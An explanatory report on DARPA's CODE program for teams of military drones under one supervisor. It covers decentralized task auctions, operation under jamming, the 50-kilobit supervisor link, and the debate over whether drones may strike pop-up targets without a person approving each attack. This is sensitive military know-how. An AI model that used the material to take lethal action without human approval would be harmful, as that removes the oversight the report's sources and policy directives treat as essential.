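# DARPA's CODE program: software for drone teams and an interface for one supervisor

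## What CODE was and the problem it addressed

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military. A "denied environment" is an area where an opponent blocks or degrades radio links, satellite navigation or access to the airspace. The program ran from 2014 to 2019 and produced software meant to let drones the military already owned work as a team under one supervisor and keep operating when an enemy jammed their radio links and GPS.

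### How the US military flew drones in 2014

When CODE began, a single drone in flight needed a pilot, a sensor operator, and a group of analysts to study what its sensors collected. Most systems required constant control over a data link, according to DARPA's early press release *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015). Jean-Charles Ledé, then the program manager, said CODE should reduce the need for high-bandwidth communication and a "deep crew bench."

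In the month CODE was announced, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014). According to the report, most Air Force drone pilots worked at bases in the United States and flew aircraft overseas. Air Force officers flew the aircraft and enlisted staff ran the sensors, while the Army and Marine Corps gave both jobs to enlisted personnel. The Air Force grew from about 400 drone pilots in 2008 to about 1,350 in 2013, but it still had fewer pilots per aircraft than its own optimum, which its officials thought was too low.

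Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the people who kept the Air Force's Predators and Global Hawks aloft, Time reported, citing charts by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. Keeping one patrol over an area around the clock generally took three drones in the region and a fourth at home for training. Replacing several crews with one supervisor would reduce only the number of people at the controls. Cutting the rest of the workforce would take other changes, such as onboard software that does some of the analysts' work.

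Drones of that period could do some things unaided. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) listed automated take-off and landing, flight along preset waypoints and automatic return to base after a lost link as proven functions, and judged that the military made too little use of them. But these functions only controlled the aircraft's flight and could not revise the mission plan. DARPA (2019) described the older practice, in which a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. Drones also depended on satellite navigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* credits precise satellite guidance, along with the software advances of the mid-1990s, with making the Predator reliable enough for routine use.

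### Why DARPA expected the arrangement to fail

The Defense Science Board wrote that most American experience with drones had come in "benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority," and it told program managers to consider physical attack, jamming and cyberattack. DARPA shared this concern. Its notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, predicted wars with heavier defenses, a contested radio spectrum and moving targets, and listed the ways in which the current inventory would fall short.

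One problem was rigidity. DARPA, which counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, complained that missiles could not adapt to a changed situation and that drones could adapt only through their operators. A truck-mounted launcher can drive away in the time it takes to send an image to an analyst and an order back. If an enemy jams the link, the order does not arrive.

Another problem was that aircraft close to the enemy did not help one another and depended on distant assets for navigation, target information and communication. Beginning with *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2015), DARPA's budget documents list less reliance on space assets as a goal. DARPA also argued that large crews were expensive and too slow for a fast-changing fight, and that using traditional methods to make existing aircraft harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible.

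That list contains two separate problems. The crews would be expensive even if every radio link worked perfectly, and jamming would cut off a drone no matter how many people operated it. DARPA proposed to address both at once by moving decisions from the ground to a group of aircraft that could share the work, rather than separately through measures such as tougher radios for the jamming and more automation of each aircraft for the crews. The forecast of future war was the agency's own, but the Defense Science Board had warned about jamming two years before the program. The board had also urged each service to start an open software project, preferably on an existing aircraft, that separated autonomy from the vehicle. CODE nearly fit that description, but a research agency ran it instead of a service.

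### Collaborative autonomy

DARPA called the remedy collaborative autonomy, which the program's summary page, *CODE*, defines as the capability of groups of drones to work together under one person's supervisory control. The drones continuously assess their own condition and surroundings and use this information to recommend team actions to the supervisor, who approves or rejects them and can change the mission. According to DARPA's 2015 release, the supervisor could also send the team to collect more data before deciding.

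The gain was supposed to come from drones helping one another. A drone with a long-range sensor could find a target and guide a less capable drone toward it until the second drone's own sensor could detect it. Several drones could view the same object from different angles and with different kinds of sensor, making a wrong identification less likely. Drones could also relay messages, help one that had lost its navigation, or arrive in greater numbers than the defenses could handle. No single drone would need every capability, and losing one would not end the mission.

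A CODE supervisor set objectives and judged proposals, whereas a remote pilot makes every moment-to-moment choice over the communications link. Supervision therefore needed far less communication and could tolerate interruptions. If the link failed altogether, the drones were to follow the intent of the mission plan without live direction, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).

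A pre-programmed missile also flies without a link, but it follows a plan fixed before launch. The plan doesn't change if the target moves or another missile in the salvo is shot down. Drones with CODE were supposed to revise the plan in flight and redistribute the work of a lost aircraft.

CODE called for explicit planning, unlike the simplest kind of swarm, although DARPA itself called its test aircraft a swarm in 2019. In that kind of swarm, every member follows the same few rules about its neighbors, such as keeping a distance and matching their heading, and a pattern emerges that no member has planned. CODE's drones could be of different types, and they were to maintain a common picture of the situation and assign particular jobs to particular aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes sharing data,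 "negotiating assignments" and synchronizing actions. A person can inspect and reject such an assignment before the aircraft carry it out, but a swarm that follows only local rules may have no plan to inspect.

In January 2015 DARPA said one person would direct "six or more" drones at the same time, in place of several people for each aircraft. The program's summary page later said one commander would direct all the unmanned vehicles that the mission required. That sounds more ambitious, but a mission might require four drones or forty, and without the only number there is no way to check whether the program reached its aim. The description of existing practice also changed. By 2019 DARPA was quoting Scott Wierzbanowski, who had succeeded Ledé as program manager, as saying that each drone had at least one operator, which counts the person at the controls but not the rest of the crew.

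### The four technical areas

DARPA released its formal solicitation, numbered DARPA-BAA-14-33, on April 25, 2014. It asked for work in four areas, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) set out:

- Autonomy of the single aircraft: software that manages a drone's subsystems, equipment and flight path, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.
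- The supervisor's interface: a way for a mission commander to follow the situation, set objectives, monitor progress and give important inputs to several drones at once.
- Autonomy of the team: software that builds and maintains a common representation of the surroundings and uses it to form joint plans that draw on each aircraft's strengths.
- An open architecture: a software framework with published interfaces, so that developers can add parts from different makers or move them between aircraft, and one that keeps the commander informed and in control despite jamming and poor communications.

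The areas were separate research topics, but a failure in any one would have kept the others from working. Suppose a drone on a search develops an engine fault. Its software has to detect the fault, keep the drone flying safely and work out what it can still do. The team's software uses that information to give the rest of the search area to another drone, and the new plan works only if that drone can fly its part without a pilot. The supervisor then has to see what changed and how it affects the mission. An interface that showed every engine reading from every aircraft would leave one person doing the work of six crews, but the supervisor would have little basis for rejecting a plan if the interface showed nothing else. How much the interface can leave out therefore depends on how well the aircraft and the team manage by themselves.

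The architecture had to carry all of these exchanges between modules that different companies had written. It also limited the other three areas, because even a good team plan fails under jamming if it requires constant, detailed messages. DARPA seems to have recognized this early. It listed among the program's first-year accomplishments starting work on an open architecture for a distributed system with very little communication, selecting candidate missions, and defining a security framework.

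### Phases, contractors and money

DARPA planned the work in three phases. Phase 1 had one track for system integrators, who would design a complete system, and another for technology developers, who would supply parts for it. The table shows the amounts DARPA expected to divide among contractors in 2014.

| Phase | Planned work | Planned end | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System analysis, architecture, design and critical technologies | Early 2016 | $14.3 million |
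| 2 | Detailed design and demonstrations in flight | Mid-2017 | $15 million |
| 3 | Full mission capability, in three series of flight tests | End of 2018 | $25 million |

Phase 1 ended with a demonstration in simulation. In June 2016 DARPA announced that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon would be the integrators for Phase 2. Six smaller contractors from Phase 1 would work with them: Soar Technology, Vencore Labs, Scientific Systems Company, SRI International, Daniel H. Wagner Associates and Smart Information Flow Technologies. Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 award was $7.4 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or about half of what DARPA had planned for the whole phase.

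Both teams flew their software on test drones. In January 2018, DARPA chose Raytheon alone to complete the software. DARPA's announcement, *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), gives no reason for choosing Raytheon over Lockheed Martin. Phase 3 therefore began about half a year later than originally scheduled. The last demonstration was in February 2019. That March, DARPA said it would finish its part that year and transfer ownership to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports naval aircraft.

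The program as a whole cost much more than the three contractor budgets. DARPA's yearly budget documents, all titled *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, list $8.0 million for CODE in fiscal year 2014, $19.0 million in 2015 (DARPA, 2016), $28.5 million in 2016 (DARPA, 2017), $28.8 million in 2017 (DARPA, 2018), and $30.1 million in 2018 and $11.0 million in 2019 (DARPA, 2019). These amounts total about $125 million, compared with $54.3 million in the 2014 plan. The plan covered only the contractors' shares, so the difference does not amount to a $71 million overrun. The budget documents do not show how much of the difference went to test ranges, government laboratories or extra contract work.

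### What is public

The sources on CODE are DARPA's press releases, program page and notices to industry, the budget documents, the trade press, and the contractors' papers and announcements. Nearly all the information in them comes from DARPA or companies it paid. GAO and the Defense Science Board described the problem independently, but both wrote before there was any CODE software to assess. The budget documents are in some ways more useful than the press releases because they record what DARPA intended to do each year and, in several editions, what it had done, though they seldom record how successful the work was.

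The software is not public. The government owns it, and the Navy offered it, with a development environment, to other parts of the Defense Department. DARPA also planned a software development kit and a simulation environment for transfer to military users with the final version. Export rules restricted access from the beginning. DARPA wrote that only US persons representing US entities could attend the 2015 meeting on the open architecture because of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control the release of military technology.

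Most of the algorithms remain unpublished too. By mid-2016 the two teams had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors. DARPA listed eight leading capabilities in its 2017 budget document, including group navigation without GPS, simultaneous arrival at a moving target from several directions, reassignment of targets after losses, and "terse communication protocols" for combining data and allocating tasks. It described each in a phrase, without equations, message formats or performance measures.

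## How the drones shared information and divided tasks

DARPA's documents make the order of a CODE team's work fairly clear, even without the unpublished calculations behind each step.

### The working cycle

Each drone first assessed its fuel, its position, which of its sensors worked, and what threatened it. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) scheduled this work early. The first flight-ready software release was to process sensor data on board, handle faults and plan complicated flight paths, while the collaboration algorithms ran only in simulation. This order makes sense because a drone that misjudges its fuel may take on a search it can't finish.

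The drone then shared the information its teammates needed. The team maintained a common picture of where each drone was, what the drones had found and which tasks remained. In a team without a central computer, each drone has to keep its own copy of that picture, and a drone that misses a message works from an older copy.

The software used the shared picture to make a joint plan, assign tasks and synchronize the tasks that depended on one another. The team then waited for the supervisor's approval or went ahead, depending on the mission's rules. DARPA wrote in 2016 that the team replanned if it lost an aircraft or met a new threat, and that it could recruit CODE drones from friendly forces nearby.

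Replanning is difficult. *Essaims de drones aériens* (Sauzier, Travaillot and colleagues, 2023), a study of drone swarms for the French naval staff, describes simulated attack helicopters that the US military used in training exercises in the 1990s. Each helicopter followed rules about when to move, and the attack usually worked. But if the scout crashed before it reported back, the others waited behind their ridge indefinitely. Sometimes the commander flew home alone because the only helicopter that relayed its messages had crashed.

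STEAM, a program by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, remedied this by giving every helicopter the same record of the team's goals and roles. If a helicopter learned that a goal was complete or impossible, it had to tell the rest. When the team noticed that its scout was gone, another suitable helicopter took over the role, or they all went home if there was none, without needing a rule written for that particular loss. Of the 1,466 rules in the attack version, 251 handled teamwork, and the same 251 worked unchanged in an escort mission. STEAM ran on Soar, a framework for AI programs that the CODE contractor Soar Technology maintains, but DARPA did not say whether CODE used either one.

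### What the drones could do for one another

In its 2015 notice to industry, DARPA listed five services that drones could provide to each other:

- Locating a target for a drone with weaker sensors. That drone needs little more than coordinates, which fit in a very short message.
- Viewing it from several angles and with different sensors. A truck may look like a missile launcher from the front but not from the side, and a heat sensor may show that its engine has been running.
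- Relaying important information. If a hill blocks the radio path between two drones, a third that can hear both passes the message on.
- Helping with navigation. A drone without GPS can calculate its position from its distances to teammates that know theirs. If the whole team loses GPS, at least some of the drones need another source, such as landmarks.
- Protecting one another, by outnumbering the defenses or by "other stratagems," which DARPA did not describe.

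Because of these services, DARPA thought a mixed team could replace one expensive aircraft. An aircraft that carries a long-range radar, a good camera, a jammer and a relay radio has to be large enough to lift and power them all, and a single missile can destroy them all at once. DARPA called such a loss "potentially catastrophic." A team could put the radar on one drone, cameras on three others and the relay on a fifth, and the commander could choose a different mix for the next mission.

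However, the team is safer only where it carries a spare. If it loses one of three camera drones, it still has two, but if it loses its only radar drone, it can no longer see far. The drones also need radio for exchanges that a single aircraft makes over a wire, and an enemy may be able to jam it. Sauzier and colleagues call a good swarm "sur-additif," meaning it achieves far more than the same aircraft would side by side, but they warn that a swarm badly fitted into a larger force can have the opposite effect.

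### Twenty behaviors and "Group 1"

The two teams chose roughly 20 autonomous behaviors after Phase 1, and DARPA planned to build only some of them in Phase 2. DARPA did not list all 20 when it announced the choice, but GovCon Wire named several capabilities that both teams showed in Phase 2: navigating without GPS, changing formation, using teammates' sensors to find and engage ground targets, and adapting to losses. The number 20 is a poor measure of how much the software could do, because changing formation is a maneuver, while adapting to a loss involves most of the working cycle.

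In one case DARPA described, the supervisor circles several drones on the display and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software makes the circled drones a sub-team, divides the search among them and gives their previous tasks to the remaining drones.

Suppose six drones are each watching one stretch of coast and the supervisor circles two of them to search a new area. The software must split that area between the two drones and spread the six stretches of coast over the other four. The second task is easy to overlook because the supervisor said nothing about the coast. Some stretches will get less attention, and if one of the circled drones carried the team's only radar, reassigning the other four can't restore radar coverage of the coast. DARPA's interface researchers therefore also worked on showing how a new plan might affect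 the mission's other objectives.

A search is one of the easier jobs to divide. In the method Sauzier and colleagues describe, the team divides the area into sectors, each of which one drone can handle. Each drone announces which sector it is taking, reports when it has finished and picks another from those left. If a drone disappears, the others can still take the sectors it never reached. This works as long as the jobs are independent. But when one drone must mark a target with a laser before another can fire, the second has to know what the first is doing and wait.

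### An auction among three drones

Besides announcing sectors, the drones need a way to decide which drone should take each one. DARPA said that the drones would negotiate their assignments but did not name the algorithm. A standard method for such problems is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009), but CODE may have used something quite different.

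The algorithm runs an auction among the drones, with no central auctioneer. Each drone bids on jobs and keeps a table of the best known bid for each job and the drone that made it. Neighboring drones exchange tables, and a drone gives up a job when it finds a better bid than its own. The "bundle" is the ordered list of jobs that a drone holds.

Take three drones and three search cells, with these flight times in minutes:

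| Drone | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The drone that bids the lowest time wins the cell. If a drone takes two cells, its total is the sum of the two times, though a real planner would count the distance from one cell to the next. To keep the example short, each drone starts by bidding only on its nearest cell.

Drone A bids 4 minutes on cell 1, B bids 5 on the same cell, and C bids 5 on cell 3. After the drones exchange bids, B drops its bid on cell 1 because A can get there sooner, and bids 6 on cell 2. B keeps cell 2 because A would need 9 minutes to reach it and C would need 7. A therefore goes to cell 1, B to cell 2 and C to cell 3, for a total of 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 minutes. No allocation has a lower total, since each cell went to the drone that could reach it fastest.

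Now suppose A crashes before any drone has set out. B and C stop receiving its messages, delete its claim and reopen the bidding on cell 1. Adding the cell would take B 5 minutes and C 10, so B takes it. B now has 5 + 6 = 11 minutes of flying and C still has 5. The total rises only from 15 to 16 minutes, but the team reaches its last cell after 11 minutes instead of 6. A planner can aim for the smallest total or the earliest finish. Lott and Honary (2026) found in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* that different methods did best on the two aims. In this example, the same allocation is best for both.

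If B and C also lose contact with each other when A crashes, both register cell 1 as free and neither receives the other's bid. B plans an 11-minute route through cells 1 and 2, and C plans a 15-minute route through cells 3 and 1. They search cell 1 twice and fly 26 minutes in total, when 16 would have been enough.

That assumes each drone still leaves the other whatever it last claimed. If each treats the other as crashed too, both will search all three cells, taking 22 minutes each and 44 in total. Sticking to the claims saves time, but if B really has crashed, C will leave cell 2 for B and nobody will search it. C can't tell whether B has been jammed or destroyed, because it would receive no messages in either case.

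*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) restates the bundle algorithm's guarantee that the drones will agree on a conflict-free allocation worth at least half of the best possible total score. But agreement depends on messages getting through. In simulations with four robots and ten targets, Lott and Honary tested a version designed for irregular communication. With perfect links, the robots reached a complete, conflict-free allocation in all 100 trials, and in 98 it stayed unchanged long enough to count as stable. When half the messages were lost, the figures fell to 35 and 9.

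Two of the other methods in that test still succeeded in every trial. In both, each robot predicts its teammates' likely actions from information it already has, instead of relying only on their bids. The test conditions favored one of them, a matching method called DMCHBA. Every robot knew all the targets and starting positions in advance, so DMCHBA sent no allocation messages that could be lost. Once the robots were moving and had to track each other over poor links, teams using DMCHBA made an average of 1.7 unnecessary repeat visits per mission.

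The auction also did better in those full missions than one would expect from its 9 stable trials. The robots kept revising their choices as they went, and the longest route in an auction team was on average about a tenth longer than with the best method. A drone team can apparently manage with an imperfect agreement if the drones keep correcting it, at least when mistakes only lead to some extra flying. The same mistake would be more serious if two drones both held back because each expected the other to jam a radar.

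### Sending conclusions instead of raw data

Even bids take up bandwidth. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls the bundle algorithm a cornerstone of its field but warns that its exchanges can overload a low-bandwidth link. A variant that transmits only when something has changed needed 52 percent less communication for equally good allocations, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*. Sauzier and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach, in which a drone estimates what information its teammates already have and weighs the benefit of a message against the risk that the enemy will detect it.

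Sending sensor data takes much more bandwidth than sending bids. A one-megapixel black-and-white image takes about a million bytes before compression. A report with an object's type, position, time of sighting and a confidence level takes roughly 50, so 20,000 reports take as much space as one image. If the drone analyzes the image itself, it can send the report and keep the image on board. It also gets the result sooner, which matters when its next move depends on it.

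*Active Collaborative Automatic Target Recognition (ACA)* (2020), from the CODE contractor Scientific Systems Company, describes software that lets drones search for and identify targets together, using cameras, heat sensors and receivers for radio signals. The software sends the operator only informative, high-priority clips. It ran in real time on a computer small enough for a small drone, and the company demonstrated it with up to 30 real and simulated aircraft.

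The company's account doesn't name CODE, but a link is very likely. DARPA funded the work, Raytheon and the government ran the live tests under a $650,000 subcontract, and the number of aircraft matches the six real and 24 virtual drones that DARPA reported for its 2018 tests at Yuma. It is harder to judge how well the software worked, because the company wrote the account as a success story and gave no figures for bandwidth or for how often the software identified a target correctly.

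Drones that share conclusions instead of raw images can more easily mistake a repeated report for independent confirmation. Suppose a launcher and a harmless truck are equally likely, and each drone's software tells them apart correctly 80 percent of the time. If two drones independently report a launcher, the chance that they are right rises to about 94 percent. But if the second drone is only repeating what it heard from the first, the chance is still 80 percent. Each report therefore has to include its origin. A drone that receives only the word "launcher" also cannot check the image and disagree. The operator can do so using the clips, but only for the cases that the software has selected.

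### When the link to the supervisor failed

CODE drones were supposed to keep the mission's intent and continue planning together instead of falling back on their last programmed missions. Wierzbanowski, the program manager, told DARPA in 2019 that getting the aircraft to keep cooperating in such conditions was the hardest part of the program.

Suppose that during the three-cell search the supervisor's link fails and A then crashes. Under the old arrangement, B would fly its programmed route to cell 2, C would fly to cell 3, and nobody would search cell 1. A team that has stored the objective "search all three cells" can detect that cell 1 is uncovered and send B. To do this, the drones need the goal, its priority and limits such as no-fly zones, as well as a list of waypoints. DARPA did not publish how CODE stored this information. The rules of engagement, rather than the ability to keep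 planning, determined whether the drones could attack without a person's approval.

The drones also have to communicate with each other. A jammer that cuts the long link to the supervisor may leave the shorter links between neighboring drones intact, in which case the auction can continue. If those links fail too, each drone has only its last copy of the common picture, and B and C may both fly to cell 1.

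The advantage of the old response was that people on the ground knew where a silent drone was going. With CODE, they would know the team's goal but not where each aircraft would be. They also could not send the team a new goal during the silence, so if friendly troops moved into cell 1, B would still go there to search for the enemy.

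## How one person was meant to direct the team over a narrow link

Even when the link to the supervisor worked, it would carry far less data than a remote pilot needs, and one person would have to use it to do the work of several crews. DARPA's solution was to have the supervisor set goals and limits and let the software work out the routes, assignments and timing.

### Delegation and plays

Christopher Miller and Harry Funk of Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), later a CODE contractor, were working on delegation to drones more than a decade before CODE. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) compared the supervisor to a quarterback, who controls a team by calling plays that every player already knows. They were working for an earlier DARPA program whose goal was for one person to control five or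 more armed drones in a realistic simulation. At the time, a single drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers.

A play in their system is a template that the supervisor and the planning software share. "Ground attack" always includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may also include suppressing air defenses with artillery, a decoy or an additional attack. The supervisor names the play and the target and can specify as much of the rest as seems worthwhile. A planning program checks that the aircraft can carry out the order and fills in what the supervisor left open, and another program adjusts the plan during the flight.

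*Delegation Architectures* describes Miller's prototype planner. In one example, the supervisor chooses "airfield denial" and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far for the fuel on board, the planner reports the problem. The prototype was for planning before takeoff, and Miller was still working on versions for aircraft already in the air.

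Miller distinguished five kinds of instruction. Applied to a search for missile launchers, they might look like this:

| Instruction | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find every launcher in this valley | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Fly up the coast, then search the valley | Follow the steps, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | Stay west of the river | Avoid the forbidden action, or report that it can't |
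| Requirement | Keep one drone over the bridge | Include it in any plan, or report that it can't |
| Policy | Finding launchers matters more than saving fuel | Choose the options that best fit the priorities |

In 2019 Jean-Charles Ledé, who had run CODE and was by then advising the Air Force Research Laboratory, told DARPA that the concept for CODE was "play-based tactics" and that people could create new tactics fairly easily from one mission to the next. This is the same idea as SIFT's playbook, but it doesn't prove that CODE used SIFT's design. When DARPA announced the second phase, it said only that SIFT and five other small companies would collaborate with the two main contractors "in various ways."

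A playbook helps the supervisor least in situations that nobody expected, because somebody has to write and test each play beforehand.

### The interface and its 2016 video

CODE's prototype interface let the supervisor combine speech with sketching, as in the "Group 1" search. It showed the team's condition, the tactical situation, and planned and alternative courses of action. Rules set before the mission determined whether the drones carried out a new plan at once or waited for the supervisor's approval.

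A video from May 2016 shows how this might look. *Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, describes it in detail. Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst, led the group that drafted the US military's policy on autonomous weapons.

In the video, one person commands four groups of aircraft named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco. Each group has two to four aircraft, for a total of eight to 16. The supervisor tells the groups to do things such as circle a place or follow a route, and the aircraft in each group coordinate among themselves.

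The supervisor then orders Disco to find and destroy all the antiaircraft artillery in an area and draws a box on the map. The computer confirms the order and the aircraft fly into the box. When they find an object, they suggest what it is, and the supervisor clicks to confirm that it is a Scud ballistic missile or an antiaircraft gun. These clicks identify the object but do not authorize an attack.

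A few seconds later a tone signals a strike plan. The software has identified an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system, with 90 percent confidence, and attaches a photo. The supervisor opens the details, sees a diagram of the expected damage with a hospital just outside the affected area, and clicks "Yes."

Confirming the object and approving the strike are sensibly separate steps, because a correctly identified launcher may still be too close to a hospital to strike. The supervisor asked for antiaircraft artillery, but the aircraft, oddly, also reported a Scud and proposed a strike on an SA-12, neither of which is artillery. Perhaps the play covered more than the spoken order did. This does no harm in the video because a person reviews the strike, but without that review the exact scope of the order would matter a great deal.

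If the 90 percent figure is accurate, a supervisor who approves ten such plans relying only on the software's identification should expect one mistaken target, and the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. The photo therefore has to help the supervisor catch mistakes.

### Six pictures through a 50-kilobit link

According to Scharre, CODE's technical specifications required developers to assume a link back to the commander of no more than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. Drones in use when Scharre was writing sent back high-definition video. A 5-megabit-per-second stream, for example, would need a hundred times the capacity of CODE's link.

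Orders fit easily on the link because the drones already store the template for each play. The radio has to carry only the play's name and a few details, such as the group and the corners of the search area. A 100-byte message would take less than a fiftieth of a second to send.

Pictures take longer. Scharre estimates that a snapshot of a military object and its surroundings needs 10 to 20 kilobytes. A byte is eight bits, so:

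- 10 kilobytes × 8 = 80 kilobits, and 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 seconds.
- 20 kilobytes × 8 = 160 kilobits, and 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 seconds.

If six drones each send one picture, the last arrives after about 10 to 19 seconds. A single uncompressed one-megapixel image would take 160 seconds. These times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else. If jamming cut the speed to a tenth, six 20-kilobyte pictures would take more than three minutes.

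Such a picture is fuzzy, but Scharre writes that even an untrained person can make out trucks or military vehicles in it. So a supervisor could reject a strike on a bus that the software had labeled a launcher. It would be much harder to tell a launcher from a good decoy or to notice a few people standing beside it. A still picture also can't show who got out of the vehicle a minute earlier or what is outside the frame.

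The photo also goes out of date, since a truck at 30 miles per hour covers about 280 yards in 19 seconds. The drone can keep sending the truck's position, which takes only a few bytes, but the supervisor would still see the old surroundings. In the video, a hospital lay just outside the estimated damage area. If the truck had driven toward it, the supervisor would have needed a new diagram and probably a new photo before approving the strike.

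The narrow link can still carry a person's yes or no on each target, at least when the targets don't all appear at once, so it is a poor reason for taking the person out of the decision. This argument doesn't apply if the link fails altogether.

### In the loop or on the loop

Military writers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action before the system takes it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. The supervisor in the May 2016 video is in the loop for every strike.

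Scharre also describes another CODE video, in which a person chooses a surface-to-air missile site as the target and sends two teams of aircraft to destroy it. On the way, a "critical pop-up target" appears. Team A turns to attack it while Team B continues to the original target. According to the video, this happens under the commander's supervision, but nobody approves the new target. Scharre concludes that the person is on the loop for pop-up targets, like a coach who can call a time-out.

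The two videos are compatible if approval is a setting, because the same software could then wait for a click on one mission and proceed without it on the next, depending on the preset rules. DARPA's program page is consistent with both videos, since it describes a supervisor who approves or disapproves team actions and also aircraft that engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement."

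The 2014 solicitation doesn't settle the matter either. In it, DARPA asked developers for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset," probably meaning a set of small images cut from larger ones, so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Scharre recognized the phrase from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy he had helped write in 2012, and notes that the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

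The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase and sets out requirements to go with it. Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, get clear feedback on its status, and switch functions on and off. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from an operator, so a team in that position that has lost its link must break off.

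Panels of three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The review covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so an armed version of CODE with a switchable approval rule would probably need it. One exception is for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones against equipment such as missile launchers. It might cover a team that fired on a launcher threatening it, but not one that diverted to attack a valuable target that posed it no danger.

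The directive may soon change. As of March 2026, the latest version dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no reliable public source confirms that the Pentagon has issued the new text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which would make the phrase harder to drop but no more precise.

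Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who wants a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, objected to CODE in *Nature* in 2015. He wrote that CODE and another DARPA program, for fast indoor flight by small drones, "foreshadow planned uses of" lethal autonomous weapons. He later told Scharre that such projects seemed to show the United States expected to be able to deploy these weapons one day.

DARPA insisted that a person would remain in charge. Ledé compared the drones to wolves that hunt in packs "with minimal communication," but said they would work under "a single human mission supervisor." Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre, "That final decision is with humans, period." But when Scharre asked whether a person would have to authorize every target, Tousley said that would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in a very intense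 war. He said DARPA's job was to "take that technical question off the table."

With this answer, Tousley conceded most of what Russell had alleged. Both expected CODE to help make it possible for drones to attack without approval for each attack, but they disagreed about whether building that option was already a step toward using it. Tousley thought policymakers and commanders should decide whether to use it. Russell's worry is understandable, because an opponent's jamming would put pressure on a commander to use whatever option existed.

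Tousley also expected jamming to be patchy, and argued that an enemy would find it harder to jam the link between two missiles flying 300 meters apart than a link of 1,000 miles. That is a good argument for the drones' links to each other, but the approval has to travel over the long link unless relay drones can carry it in short hops. DARPA's illustrations showed such relays, leading back to a crewed aircraft away from the fighting.

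Scharre seems right that the public record allows either arrangement, and later tests did not settle the question. In 2018, DARPA reported that drones had engaged both planned and pop-up targets behind a simulated air defense, in scenarios without communications or GPS. It did not say whether the supervisor had approved the pop-up targets while some link still worked or the mission's rules had allowed the drones to proceed without approval.

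Some defenders of autonomous weapons think the "loop" language is the problem. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online military journal, it implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and human judgment enters when a person authorizes force before launch. The argument works well for a missile fired at a chosen radar but less well for a pop-up target, because the person who authorized the mission didn't know that the target existed and could only have judged what kinds of target were acceptable, and where.

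### Whether one person could keep up

DARPA's releases and program page say that CODE would reduce the supervisor's burden, but they include no measurements of workload, how quickly supervisors answered requests, or how often they approved a bad plan.

The closest evidence is in *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* (Ficken, 2017), which describes an Army trial of SCORCH, a system that let one person direct up to three drones. SCORCH was meant for a mission commander aboard a helicopter who already had other work. It ran the tasks and alerted the commander when an important decision came up. Over two days, sixteen Army aviators trained with it, used it in a simulator and gave interviews. The Army reported better performance and situational awareness with no increase in workload. One aviator described using quiet moments to assign drones to the next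 phase of the mission.

That is encouraging, but the Army's public affairs office published the account without any scores. Three drones are also half as many as the six real aircraft in CODE's last demonstration, and doubling the number can more than double the difficulty. Suppose each drone needs a decision every two minutes on average, at random times, and each decision takes 15 seconds. With three drones, the supervisor is busy for an average of 22.5 seconds per minute, and a request waits an average of 4.5 seconds before the supervisor gets to it. With six, the supervisor is busy for 45 seconds per minute and the average wait is 22.5 seconds, five times as long. With eight, the supervisor has no free time and the backlog keeps growing.

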